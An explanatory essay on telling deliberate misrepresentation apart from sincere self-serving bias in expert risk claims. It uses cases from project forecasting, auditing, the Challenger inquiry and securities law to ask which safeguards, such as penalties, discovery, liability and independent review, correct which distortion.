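# Matching safeguards to deliberate deception and to sincere self-serving bias in expert risk claims

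## What deliberate deception and sincere bias are

A risk claim is a statement about how likely or how bad a harm is, or about what somebody has done to prevent it. Engineers make such claims about bridges and rockets, auditors about company accounts, and AI developers about the systems they release. The people who know enough to make a risk claim often have a stake in it, because what they say can affect their pay, equity, career or standing. An expert with a stake can understate a risk deliberately, by saying something they don't believe, or sincerely, by believing something because it suits them. Researchers in auditing, law, psychology and public works have studied both kinds of distortion, and some of them argue that each needs its own remedy. Deception here means deception by people and organisations, not by AI models.

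Suppose a company is about to sell a new product and asks the team that built it how likely the product is to cause a serious accident. The team members own shares in the company. If they answer one in ten, the directors will probably delay the launch, perhaps for years, and the shares will lose much of their value. They answer one in a hundred, but an outsider who had seen every test result and owned no shares would have said one in ten.

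### What the team believed, and why

What went wrong depends on what the team members believed when they gave the figure and how they came to believe it.

If they thought the risk was higher than one in a hundred and gave the lower figure to save the launch, they engaged in strategic misrepresentation, which means they stated or implied something they did not believe, or hid something they knew, in order to gain by it. The term is common in research on large construction projects. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, defines it as a tendency to distort or misstate information deliberately and systematically for strategic purposes. He includes a consultant's recollection of asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer, who had a fair idea of the right number but kept it to himself, replied that "if we gave the true expected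 outcome costs nothing would be built".

The team may also have believed its own figure. In sincere self-serving bias, people's beliefs are skewed towards their own interests without their knowing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how people with a stake in a conclusion concentrate on the evidence for it and, when they cannot ignore the evidence against it, examine that evidence more severely. The team might, for example, check the test rig after a bad result, find a fault and discard the result, but leave the rig unchecked after a good one. Each decision is defensible, and the members sincerely conclude from the remaining results that the risk is low.

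The philosopher William Clifford gave the classic example of a sincere but self-serving belief in his nineteenth-century essay *The Ethics of Belief*. A shipowner is about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself of all the voyages it has survived until his doubts go away and he is sincerely convinced that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford still held him guilty of the deaths, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had.

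The shipowner is hard to call "unaware", because he once had doubts and got rid of them. How much people in his position know about what they are doing is unresolved, according to *The Law of Good People*, Feldman's book on how law should treat people who do wrong without fully seeing it. Some researchers find that self-interest works automatically, while others describe people who justify themselves afterwards in full awareness. Risk claims can usually be sorted by what the speaker believed when making them. The owner misrepresented the ship if he still doubted her when he sold the tickets and called her sound, but he was biased if his doubts had gone by then.

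### Belief error and reporting gap

A little arithmetic keeps the two distortions apart when both are present. Let *p* be the estimate that an informed, impartial assessor would reach, *b* the estimate the team believes, and *r* the estimate its report is meant to leave with the audience. Then

*p* − *r* = (*p* − *b*) + (*b* − *r*)

The left side is the total shortfall. The first bracket is the belief error, the difference between what the evidence supports and what the team believes. The second is the reporting gap, the difference between what the team believes and what it tells others.

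In an invented example for the product, *p* is 10%, *b* is 4% and *r* is 1%. The report is nine percentage points too low. Six of those points are belief error, which here comes from bias, and the other three are the reporting gap, which is deception. A perfectly candid team would still have reported 4%, less than half of what the evidence supported.

Whether bias or deception contributes more to the error depends somewhat on how it is measured. In percentage points, bias lowers the figure twice as much as deception does. In ratios, which many people find more natural for small probabilities, deception lowers it more, because the team believes the risk is 2.5 times smaller than it is and then reports a quarter of what it believes. Bias and deception can also shift the figure in opposite directions. Suppose an overly pessimistic team believes the risk is 14% and says 10% to protect the launch.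 Its figure equals *p*, but the team has still misrepresented what it thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a similar case from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. A prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, which depends on what the speaker believes.

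In practice *r* is usually written down and somebody can often approximate *p*, but *b* is in people's heads. The physicist Richard Feynman faced this problem on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, and their managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The record of earlier rockets was closer to the engineers' estimates. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 reasonable for mature designs.

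The managers' estimate of the risk was about a thousand times lower than the engineers'. Feynman could not say how much of that difference was reporting gap and how much was belief error. He wrote that perhaps the managers wanted to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the funds coming, or perhaps they sincerely believed the number and had hardly talked to their own engineers. The difference is nearly all reporting gap if the first explanation is right, and all belief error if the second is.

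The same uncertainty lay behind a dispute over cost overruns on large projects. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had attributed these to optimism, an error in *b*. Flyvbjerg objected in 2003 that forecasters falsify their figures to get projects started, which is an error in *r*. He argued that experts should have learned from honest mistakes, yet the overruns kept recurring. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that experts do not reliably learn from such mistakes, whether their own or others'. They seem right on that narrow point, because either optimism or deception would produce a long run of low forecasts. According to Flyvbjerg, he and Kahneman later agreed that both contribute, and that deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise.

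Moore and colleagues think that intentional corruption among auditors is probably the exception and that unconscious bias is far more common, which is closer to Kahneman's view. Flyvbjerg bases his argument on project outcomes and on what insiders told him and other researchers, while Moore and colleagues rely largely on psychology experiments. Nobody in this debate has measured *b* across a large set of real forecasts or audits, so how common each distortion is remains a matter of judgment.

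### Honest error and bad luck

A low estimate can also be a plain mistake. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, sort forecasting errors into delusions (or honest mistakes), deceptions, and bad luck. Their first category is too wide here because it includes both an engineer who misplaces a decimal point and one whose shares have biased her reading of the tests. Both are sincere, and in both cases *b* differs from *p*, but the stake contributed only to the second engineer's error. A mistake is honest error if the engineer would have made it even with no shares, or with a bonus for finding dangers.

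Honest errors can fall mostly on one side of the truth. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an experiment in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses. The students took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, though they had no evident stake in giving an early date. People are optimistic about their own plans even when nobody pays them to be. A team's record of low risk estimates is therefore weak evidence that its equity caused them. Better evidence would come from asking people without equity to judge the same test results and seeing whether their estimates are higher.

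Bad luck affects the outcome, but it doesn't make the claim wrong or dishonest. If *p*, *b* and *r* are all 10% and the accident happens, nobody misjudged the risk or misled anyone. Good luck can hide an understated risk, which is easier to overlook. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 1%, no accident happens nine times out of ten, and the team appears to have been right. Feynman saw NASA officials reason this way about rocket seals that had eroded on earlier flights without disaster, and compared it to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain errors that recur across many cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that managers commonly blame it for disappointing projects, but they also cite a study of major projects in 20 countries in which nine out of ten ran over budget.

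### Three cases at the edges

**A true but misleading statement.** The team truthfully announces that the product ran for 400 hours without a serious fault, but does not add that it kept the product away from the conditions that worry it most. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In the paper's example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate tells her, truthfully, that more than a hundred people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. She concludes, as he intended, that he has good alternatives.

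Flyvbjerg treats strategic misrepresentation as lying by definition. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a palter is not a lie, though it can deceive. It still counts as strategic misrepresentation in the sense used above, which covers what a speaker states, implies or hides. This is also why *r* has to stand for the estimate the team means to convey. If the members believe 4% and choose their 400 hours so that the public will think 1%, the reporting gap is three points, just as if they had printed the lower number. However, they have not uttered a knowing falsehood, which is a statement the speaker knows to be false when making it. If they honestly think the 400 hours are a fair summary, there is no reporting gap, though their idea of what is fair may be biased.

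The team leader confidently declares the product safe without having made any estimate, so *b* may not exist. In a similar example from the philosophical literature, a man with no belief either way about the condition of a bridge convinces a woman that it is safe, when it is not. Some philosophers count this as deception because he did not believe what he got her to believe.

English law is similar. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false representation is fraudulent if its maker knew it was false, did not believe it was true, or was reckless, not caring whether it was true. A careless false statement is not fraud if its maker honestly believed it, although the carelessness may be evidence of fraud. The directors had told investors that their company had the right to run steam trams. That right depended on the Board of Trade's approval, which the Board later refused.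 The directors had honestly expected approval, so the shareholder who sued them lost. LawTeacher's summary of the case, updated in March 2026, describes the ruling as still good law.

A leader who calls a product safe without checking may or may not believe it. If he has no view, he implies a belief he does not hold, and doing so to save the launch is strategic misrepresentation, though again not a knowing falsehood. If he does believe the product is safe, and never checked because the answer was welcome, he is biased, like the shipowner. If he was merely busy, and would have skipped the check whatever his financial stake, he made an honest but negligent error.

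**A spokesperson who repeats a colleague's lie.** The team leader believes the risk is 4% but tells the company's spokesperson it is 1%. She has no reason to doubt him and gives the figure to the press. Her reporting gap is zero because she believes what she says. Her belief is nine points too low, but she isn't biased in the relevant sense, because she trusted a colleague rather than bending the evidence. Many philosophers would say that she misled the public without deceiving it, because they use "deceive" only for misleading people on purpose.

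The leader committed the strategic misrepresentation inside the company, before any public statement. In such a case, there is no single answer to what the company believed, so the two questions have to be put separately to each person who passed the number on. That chain can be long. Flyvbjerg and colleagues trace the forecasts for a publicly funded tunnel from analysts and contractors to a local government, then to a state government and finally to the taxpayers, with different interests at every level. If the spokesperson had suspected something and preferred not to ask, her case would no longer be clear, and she would be responsible for some of the error.

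### The safeguards

Several legal and institutional tools are relevant to risk claims like the team's. Discovery is the legal power to compel documents and testimony in a lawsuit and, loosely, can also mean official demands for records. It could uncover an email in which a team member wrote "4%". Liability is a duty to pay for harm. Some forms depend on what the liable person knew or how careful they were, while strict liability applies regardless of care or state of mind. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish people who report wrongdoing or danger, such as a team member who tells a regulator about the higher figure.

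In independent evaluation, an outside person or body that does not depend on the party being judged forms its own judgment. Adversarial review assigns people, inside or outside the company, to find what is wrong with a claim. Structural separation means that the people who judge a risk do not gain or lose from the verdict. Moore and colleagues name three ties that obstruct this separation for auditors: managers hire and fire the auditors who check them, auditors go on to take jobs with their clients, and audit firms sell their clients other services.

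## The argument that the remedy must fit the cause

The team that reported a 1% risk, when it believed 4% and the evidence supported 10%, could improve its figure in two ways. If the directors threatened to dismiss anyone who lied, the members might report the 4% they believed. To get to 10%, the company would need somebody who could read the test results without owning the shares. A general argument for matching safeguards to distortions follows the same reasoning in five steps:

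1. People who deceive know that their risk claim is too low, while people with a sincere self-serving bias believe theirs.
2. Sanctions for lying work because people fear that somebody will catch them doing what they know to be wrong.
3. Structural separation and outside review work by changing who forms the judgment.
4. Each kind of safeguard therefore corrects one distortion and largely misses the other.
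5. Regulators, courts and boards can tell well enough which distortion dominates, so they can choose the safeguard that fits.

Most of the material for these steps comes from research on auditing, law enforcement and public works. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Moore and colleagues argued that American reformers had focused on corrupt auditors and neglected unconscious bias. Feldman made a similar argument about law enforcement in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explained "delusion" and "deception" in forecasts for large construction projects separately, and proposed partly separate remedies for them.

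### Knowing and half-knowing

Many people may fall somewhere between knowing and not knowing, although the difference in belief between liars and the sincere looks true by definition. A review of Feldman's book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes self-serving thought as mostly subconscious, though sometimes with "glimmers of recognition". Moore and colleagues also leave open when a bias becomes conscious, and when corruption becomes so automatic that people stop noticing it. If most experts with a stake are half aware of what they are doing, a scheme with one remedy for liars and another for the sincere has no remedy designed for them.

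Some experimental evidence suggests that bias can be fully sincere. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared the public statements and private judgments of people with a conflict of interest. If participants had only been slanting their public statements, their private judgments should have followed the evidence, because they had clear incentives to be objective in private. Their private judgments were also biased, and the researchers concluded that they believed what they had said. In the terms used earlier, the participants had a belief error and little or no reporting gap.

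This shows that an expert can be badly wrong in her own favour without lying, but not how common sincere bias is among professionals with years of pay at stake. Half-aware experts are also less of a problem for the argument if awareness comes in degrees, because the more people know, the more a threat can deter them. An engineer with a nagging doubt about her figure has some reason to fear an investigation, though less than a colleague who made up his.

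### Fear of getting caught

A simple model shows why knowledge matters to deterrence. Suppose an engineer gains *G* by understating a risk, and would pay a penalty *F* if somebody caught her. She puts the chance of that at *q*. If she is calculating and cares only about money, she tells the truth when

*q* × *F* > *G*

An expert considering whether to lie about a risk, with $100,000 to gain and a $1 million penalty if caught, tells the truth if she thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in ten. A colleague who sincerely believes the risk is low thinks there is nothing to catch. He therefore puts that chance, *q*, close to zero, and even a $10 million penalty would hardly change his behaviour. Moore and colleagues make the general point that conscious corruption and unconscious bias "respond to different incentives", though they add that exactly how each responds still needs study.

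Feldman (2017), in *Using behavioral ethics to curb corruption*, reaches much the same conclusion from the psychology of ordinary wrongdoing. People tend to think they are more moral and law-abiding than they are, so they assume that legal threats are meant for other, "bad" people. Someone who would never take a cash bribe may accept tickets to a sports event from a client with few qualms. A mayor will find it hard to admit to himself that he acts for anything but the city's good, even when his decisions look self-interested to everyone else. Feldman also warned that classic anti-corruption measures sometimes make normally well-intentioned people more likely to engage in misconduct.

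He proposes relying more on designing situations in advance and less on liability after the event. Assaf Hamdani, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2019, applied the idea to company directors. Independent directors may have to approve a deal between the company and its controlling shareholder, who can nominate them. They may persuade themselves that a bad deal is good for the other shareholders too. Hamdani infers that changing how directors are elected might prevent such decisions, but that more liability would not.

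However, the law can also penalise carelessness, which gives sincere people something to fear. An engineer who is liable for careless estimates has a reason to inspect the test rig after good results as well as bad ones, even if she has never thought of lying. A firm that has to pay for its employees' mistakes has a reason to look for their biases. Moore and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation leads accounting firms to build their own protections against bias, but they doubt that it does so reliably. Lawsuits are distant and uncertain compared with a client's immediate displeasure, and a partner whose career depends on one client has different interests from the firm's. They add that people who face a certain loss tend to risk a larger one to avoid it.

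That last point applies to liars as well. In the example, an engineer who puts her chance of getting caught at 15% faces an expected penalty of $150,000, which is more than the $100,000 she would lose by telling the truth. She may still take the gamble, even though she knows she is lying. Slow and uncertain penalties are therefore weak against both distortions. More frequent inspections could raise a liar's estimate of *q*, but they have much less effect on someone who believes there is nothing to find.

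Law can also influence people by informing them. Nadler's review of Feldman, *Ordinary People and the Rationalization of Wrongdoing* (2020), begins with the American university admissions scandal of March 2019, in which prosecutors charged more than fifty people. Some of them probably knew they were committing crimes, but others seem to have convinced themselves that this was how the system worked. Nadler would keep the threat of sanctions and add law that makes plain what the conduct means, so that people find it harder to deceive themselves. For risk claims, a rule might state that leaving failed tests out of a report is misrepresentation. Such a rule would threaten engineers who hide failed tests on purpose, and it might also correct those who thought the omission was routine. The claim about fear therefore holds for threats against knowing falsehood but is too narrow for legal rules in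 general.

### A different judge

Outside review and structural separation can work even if the expert never notices her bias, because someone else makes the judgment. Reference class forecasting relies even less on the expert, because it predicts an outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past cases instead of from the details of the current case.

It also matters whether a reviewer forms a judgment or approves one. Moore and colleagues cite experiments by Kristina Diekmann and others in which people were somewhat more cautious about indulging their biases when they made their own proposals than when they only accepted or rejected somebody else's. American auditors mostly do the latter. Management prepares the accounts, and the auditor decides whether they comply with accounting principles. Moore and colleagues propose that auditors make a set of independent assessments instead.

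The new judge may bring biases of her own. Moore and colleagues describe research that found that even a superficial affiliation with a partisan leads people to interpret ambiguous information in the partisan's favour, and that professionals are as vulnerable to such motivated biases as laypeople. She may also know less. Defenders of existing arrangements point out that people with a stake often have the most relevant expertise, and that an auditor who also consults for a client may understand its business better.

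If reviewers become biased because they depend on the people they review, the natural response is to separate them more completely rather than give up on separation. Reviewers' ignorance is harder to deal with. An interviewee quoted by Flyvbjerg and colleagues explained that planners often know a project's real costs, and know that the budget is too low, but find it difficult to tell politicians. A reviewer who received only the official budget and its supporting papers could be impartial and still be wrong. She needs the planners' own figures, and if they won't share them, someone must have the power to make them.

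### What each safeguard leaves uncorrected

Even a perfectly effective penalty for lying would not correct the team's mistaken belief. A competent evaluator with no stake and all the test results would correct both the bias and the deception, because nobody would have to rely on the team's figure. But if the team hid its worst results from her, she might estimate the risk at only 5% instead of 10%.

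The claim that each safeguard mostly fails to address the other distortion is about half right. Penalties for lying do little about sincere bias, but outside review can correct deception if the deceivers don't control the evidence.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend review on roughly this basis. Their remedies for deception include independent peer review, scrutiny by national audit offices, and criminal penalties for the worst forecasts. They also want the bodies that propose and approve a project to share responsibility for cost overruns, and private financiers to put up at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee. They recommend reference class forecasting for both delusion and deception. It starts from what finished projects cost, so a promoter's low estimate has less influence on the result, whether he believed it or made it up. Someone still has to choose which past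 projects are comparable, and that choice can be manipulated.

Accountability can also affect sincere beliefs. Moore and colleagues report that people reason more self-critically when they must justify themselves to an audience whose expertise they value, whose respect they need and whose views they can't easily guess. An audience with obvious preferences has the opposite effect. Auditors usually answer to clients and superiors who want a particular conclusion, which encourages auditors to think of reasons to accept it.

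The sharpest dispute over matching remedies to causes concerned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The Act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally liable for inaccurate financial reports and increased the penalties for fraud. It also created a board to inspect auditors and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Moore and colleagues argued that these reforms were insufficient because Congress had mainly targeted intentional corruption and left in place the conflicts of interest that produce bias. For example, audit firms could still sell tax services to their audit clients, and a firm could keep a client as long as its lead partner rotated off the account after five years.

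In *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, Nelson (2006) replied that they had given too little attention to the companies being audited. The reforms changed the incentives and actions of clients as well as auditors, and so could make audit failures less likely. For example, a chief executive who fears prosecution may stop inflating the accounts, and a biased auditor then has fewer false numbers to approve. A penalty for one person's deception can therefore limit the harm from another person's sincere bias. Nelson concluded that researchers should study the reforms' intended and unintended effects before legislators enacted more.

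Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in the same journal with *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*. They argued that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend a system that destroyed auditors' independence for their own financial benefit. This may be a good reason not to wait, but Nelson's point about clients could be right whoever benefits from it. Auditors could be sincerely biased, as Moore and colleagues believed, and penalties on executives could still reduce the number of bad audits.

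Emory Business' *Exploring the scholarly inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015), a later university profile of an accounting researcher, gives some support to both sides. It credits the Act and its inspection board with improving audit quality, but calls unconscious bias a pressing problem that the profession has yet to address. The profile summarizes expert opinion and does not measure how much of the improvement came from penalties and how much from inspection.

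### Telling the two apart

Even if each safeguard suited one distortion perfectly, someone would still have to determine which distortion was present. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that delusion and deception are often difficult to tell apart in practice. Feldman acknowledges that it is hard to prove that people are unaware of their selfish intentions. Investigators who look for direct evidence of deception, such as an incriminating email, may find nothing because the experts were sincere or because they were careful about what they wrote down.

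Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer a way round this problem, which is to look at the forecaster's situation. They ask whether the forecaster's incentives are aligned with those of the people who rely on the forecast, and whether forecasters can learn from outcomes. Learning is easiest when similar cases come up often and the results are quick and clear. The two questions give a grid with four cells:

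| | Good opportunity to learn | Poor opportunity to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives misaligned** | Deception: release dates for computer games | Delusion and deception: one-off concert halls and stadiums |
| **Incentives aligned** | Relatively few errors: weather forecasts | Delusion: start-ups run by their owners |

Meteorologists have no reason to lie and soon find out whether their forecasts were right. Owners of small start-ups have little reason to deceive themselves deliberately, but few have started many companies before. In a study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, a third of entrepreneurs regard their success as certain, although more than 80% of such ventures fail. Games companies release many titles and ought to know how long the work takes, but they still announce dates that they don't keep. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to a wish to pre-empt sales of competitors'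 games. Planners of a concert hall face political pressure and may do the task only once in their careers.

The best-known evidence for the grid comes from transport. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was a main cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Rail promoters in the United States typically compete for discretionary grants from a limited budget, so forecasting more passengers can win money that would otherwise go to another city. Road money usually arrives as a block grant, which individual roads don't compete for in the same way. Rail projects also overrun their budgets by about twice as much as road projects on average, and their planners overestimate passenger numbers by around 100%, a bias that researchers do not find in road forecasts.

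The stated causes differ strikingly, but a slant appears among them only if somebody identified it and was willing to report it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves caution that road forecasts can be deceptive too. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. Road projects are more common, so their planners have more chances to learn, and some of the difference in accuracy could come from experience.

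Chemical plants show the effect of experience more clearly. The same companies build both ordinary and "pioneer" plants, so their incentives are similar, but they build ordinary plants more often and make more accurate forecasts for them. In a RAND Corporation study of 44 pioneer plants, construction costs were more than twice the initial estimates. This suggests that a lack of experience can produce large errors without any extra motive to deceive.

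Using the grid to choose between penalties and outside review has a more basic problem. In the grid, misaligned incentives are a sign of deception, whereas Moore and colleagues treat the same incentives as a cause of sincere bias. The grid's "delusion" is mainly ordinary optimism, which doesn't require a stake. A rail planner whose job depends on a grant might inflate the passenger forecast knowingly, or might honestly find the optimistic assumptions more convincing. The grid puts him in the same cell either way. It can therefore help separate distortion caused by a stake from optimism unrelated to one, but it can't show whether an expert with a stake is lying.

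Nadler suggests that the distinction between deliberate deception and sincere bias may matter less than it seems, because identifying the situations in which people go wrong is more important than identifying the "good people". A regulator could then act on a conflict of interest without deciding what each planner intended. How far a regulator can safely ignore motives depends on what happens when the remedy is wrong. Penalties might frighten honest experts into saying as little as possible, and a reviewer who assumed good faith might accept doctored data. Feldman concedes that nobody yet knows how much harm the wrong intervention does, or what proportion of the people who commit any particular kind of misconduct do so knowingly.

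## Penalties for knowing falsehood, liability and discovery

In the model above, an engineer tells the truth if the expected penalty, *q* × *F*, exceeds her gain, *G*. The penalty that lawmakers need therefore depends on the chance of getting caught, *q*:

*F* > *G* / *q*

If one lie in three comes to light, for example, the penalty has to exceed three times the gain.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface, so the researchers compared these clients with other companies. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year. The true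 detection rate may be lower, since the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too. However, their measures include alleged fraud and other misreporting, so some of the cases may not have involved a lie.

Someone who uncovers a false statement must still prove that the speaker knew it was false. If investigators find one false risk claim in three and can prove knowledge in half of those cases, *q* is one in six and the penalty has to exceed six times the gain. False risk claims are probably harder to catch than false accounts. A company that invents revenue may eventually run out of cash, but when a company understates a risk, often no accident happens to reveal it.

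A sincere expert believes he is telling the truth, so he can foresee being penalized only if someone falsely accuses him of lying. That risk may make him choose his words more carefully or say less, but it gives him little reason to wonder whether his estimate is wrong.

### What discovery can find

Discovery raises *q* for liars because a reporting gap often leaves traces. If the product in the running example causes an accident, the victims' lawyers can demand the team's emails, drafts and test logs, and question its members under oath. They can then compare these records with the company's public statements at the time. If a press release gave the risk as 1% and the team leader had put it at 4% in an email the week before, the email is evidence of a reporting gap. The dates matter because a knowing falsehood depends on what the speaker knew when making the statement. It also matters who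 saw each email, because one that the spokesperson never saw is no evidence that she lied.

The email would expose the three percentage points of deception but not the six points of bias, since the team sincerely believed the 4% figure. Moore and colleagues describe how this limit affected a dispute over auditors. At hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, looked for a "smoking gun", an email or memo showing that auditors had knowingly slanted their work to protect consulting fees. Accounting lobbyists and the heads of the largest firms replied that there was no evidence that any audit had been tainted this way.

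Moore and colleagues considered this the wrong test. Even if consulting fees distort audits, proving that they distorted a particular one is nearly as hard as proving that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. More importantly, auditors with an unconscious bias may never write anything incriminating, because they have no corrupt intent to reveal. Incriminating evidence sometimes emerges, as it did with Waste Management, an Andersen client that overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. But a regulator who waits for such evidence will miss cases of sincere bias.

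This is a good reason not to clear a profession of bias just because a search found nothing, but it doesn't show that the profession is biased, since impartial auditors would leave the same innocent-looking files. The comparison with smoking suggests that a better test is to compare many audits by firms with and without large consulting fees. Researchers have done this, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the results are controversial. Some studies found that high fees biased auditors' judgment, and others disputed that finding.

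Discovery can sometimes reveal bias indirectly. Test logs might show that the team inspected its rig after every bad result and never after a good one. That pattern would help a court understand how the team came to believe the 4% figure. It can appear in honest records, so it would not prove that anyone lied, and it is most useful under rules that don't require proof of a lie.

Some biases may turn into deception over time. Moore and colleagues suggest that Andersen could have come to approve Enron's accounts one step at a time. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, he overlooks something slightly worse, because objecting would call his earlier decision into question. In the third, he endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are covering up the violations. This is a hypothesis,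 but if many cases develop this way, incriminating records will appear only near the end, after much of the harm has happened.

### Liability without proof of lying

The law can also make people pay for harm without proof that they lied. Under negligence they pay if they failed to take reasonable care, and under strict liability they pay even if they were careful.

Suppose that an accident with the product would cause $1 billion of harm. The true risk is 10%, the company believes it is 4%, and a precaution costing $60 million would remove the risk completely. The company is strictly liable, so its directors calculate what they expect to pay in damages without the precaution:

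4% × $1 billion = $40 million

The damages they expect are less than the precaution's $60 million cost, so they decline to buy it. At the true risk, the expected damages are $100 million, so the precaution would have been worth $40 million more than it cost.

Strict liability deals with the reporting gap fairly well in this example. Telling the public 1% doesn't reduce what the company will owe after an accident, so the directors act on the 4% they believe. If they had privately believed 10%, they would have bought the precaution whatever they said in public. They might still lie for other reasons, such as to win customers or a licence. But strict liability doesn't correct the belief error, and directors who believe any figure below 6% will still make the mistake of not buying the precaution.

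Higher damages could change the decision. If a court awarded two and a half times the harm, the directors would expect to pay 4% of $2.5 billion, or $100 million, which equals the true expected harm. Any award over $1.5 billion would persuade them to buy the precaution. However, the court would have to know how biased the company was to choose the multiple. A company that believed the risk was 0.5% would buy the precaution only if it faced damages of more than $12 billion. An unbiased company facing the $2.5 billion award would expect to pay $250 million, and might spend far more on precautions than they were worth.

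Damages also can't exceed what a company can pay. If this company had only $500 million, even directors who correctly believed the risk was 10% would expect to lose just $50 million, and would decline the precaution. Legislators can also weaken the threat. According to Moore and colleagues, a 1995 securities law, which the accounting industry generously supported, significantly reduced accounting firms' exposure. Under the earlier rule of joint and several liability, one defendant could have to pay for everyone's share of the harm. The law instead made defendants liable in proportion to their responsibility.

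An insurer could correct the belief error by making its own estimate. Suppose it puts the risk at 10% and, leaving aside its costs and profit, offers to cover the company for $100 million, or for almost nothing if the company buys the precaution. The directors will now pay $60 million for the precaution to avoid a $100 million premium, even if they still think the insurer is wrong. But if insurance is optional, they will probably decline it, because they think the cover is worth only $40 million. The solution therefore depends on a law, or perhaps a lender, that requires them to insure.

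The insurer also needs good information. If it relies on the company's summary, it may charge for a 4% risk or a 1% risk. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers for companies that have suffered cyberattacks frequently refuse to give insurers any written documents about the breach. They fear that sharing the documents would help people suing the company obtain them. This makes it harder for insurers to learn which security measures work.

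Negligence has a similar weakness. A court that accepted the 10% figure might well find it careless to forgo a $60 million precaution against $100 million of expected harm. The directors don't anticipate that verdict, because by their own estimate the precaution isn't worth buying. Negligence rules work better on biased people when they specify conduct. If engineers have to inspect the rig after every test, the team knows whether it has done so, whatever it believes about the risk.

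### Sincere opinions in American securities law

Most risk claims are at least partly opinions, and a speaker can defend a mistaken opinion by saying that it was honest. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) is the main American authority on how far this defence goes in securities offerings. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, had filed a registration statement, which companies must generally do before selling securities to the public. In it, the company said it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

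The funds sued Omnicare, a pharmacy company, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets buyers sue over any company's registration statement, including an AI developer's, if it contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers do not have to prove an intention to deceive, and the funds expressly disclaimed any allegation of fraud. They argued that Omnicare's statement was false because its conduct was illegal, whatever its officers believed.

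The Court rejected that argument. In Justice Elena Kagan's example, a chief executive says she believes that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If she sincerely believes it, her statement is true even if a competitor has released a better set. It would be untrue if she didn't believe it, because saying "I believe" asserts a fact about her own mind. She could also be liable if she included a false factual claim in the opinion, such as that the televisions were the best because they used a patented technology, when they did not.

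An opinion can also mislead when the speaker omits facts about its basis. Investors who read that a company believes its conduct is lawful will usually assume that it made some meaningful legal inquiry. If the company never consulted a lawyer, or knew that its lawyers disagreed, the statement may mislead them even if it is sincere. Likewise, the chief executive's honest belief that her televisions are the best won't protect her if she never looked at her competitors' specifications.

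Liability for omitted facts can therefore cover some sincere self-serving bias. If the product team's company wrote in a registration statement that it believed the product was safe, but omitted that the team had discarded most of the bad test results, investors could argue that the opinion lacked the basis they would expect. They could argue this even without an email in which somebody admitted to believing 4%.

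The rule doesn't require a company to disclose every fact that counts against its opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company can leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. Investors who sue must identify particular facts that the company omitted about its inquiry or knowledge. A speaker who disbelieves her own opinion isn't liable if it happens to be correct, so Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally told the truth, wouldn't be liable. Other securities offences do require proof of intent. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had misled investors.

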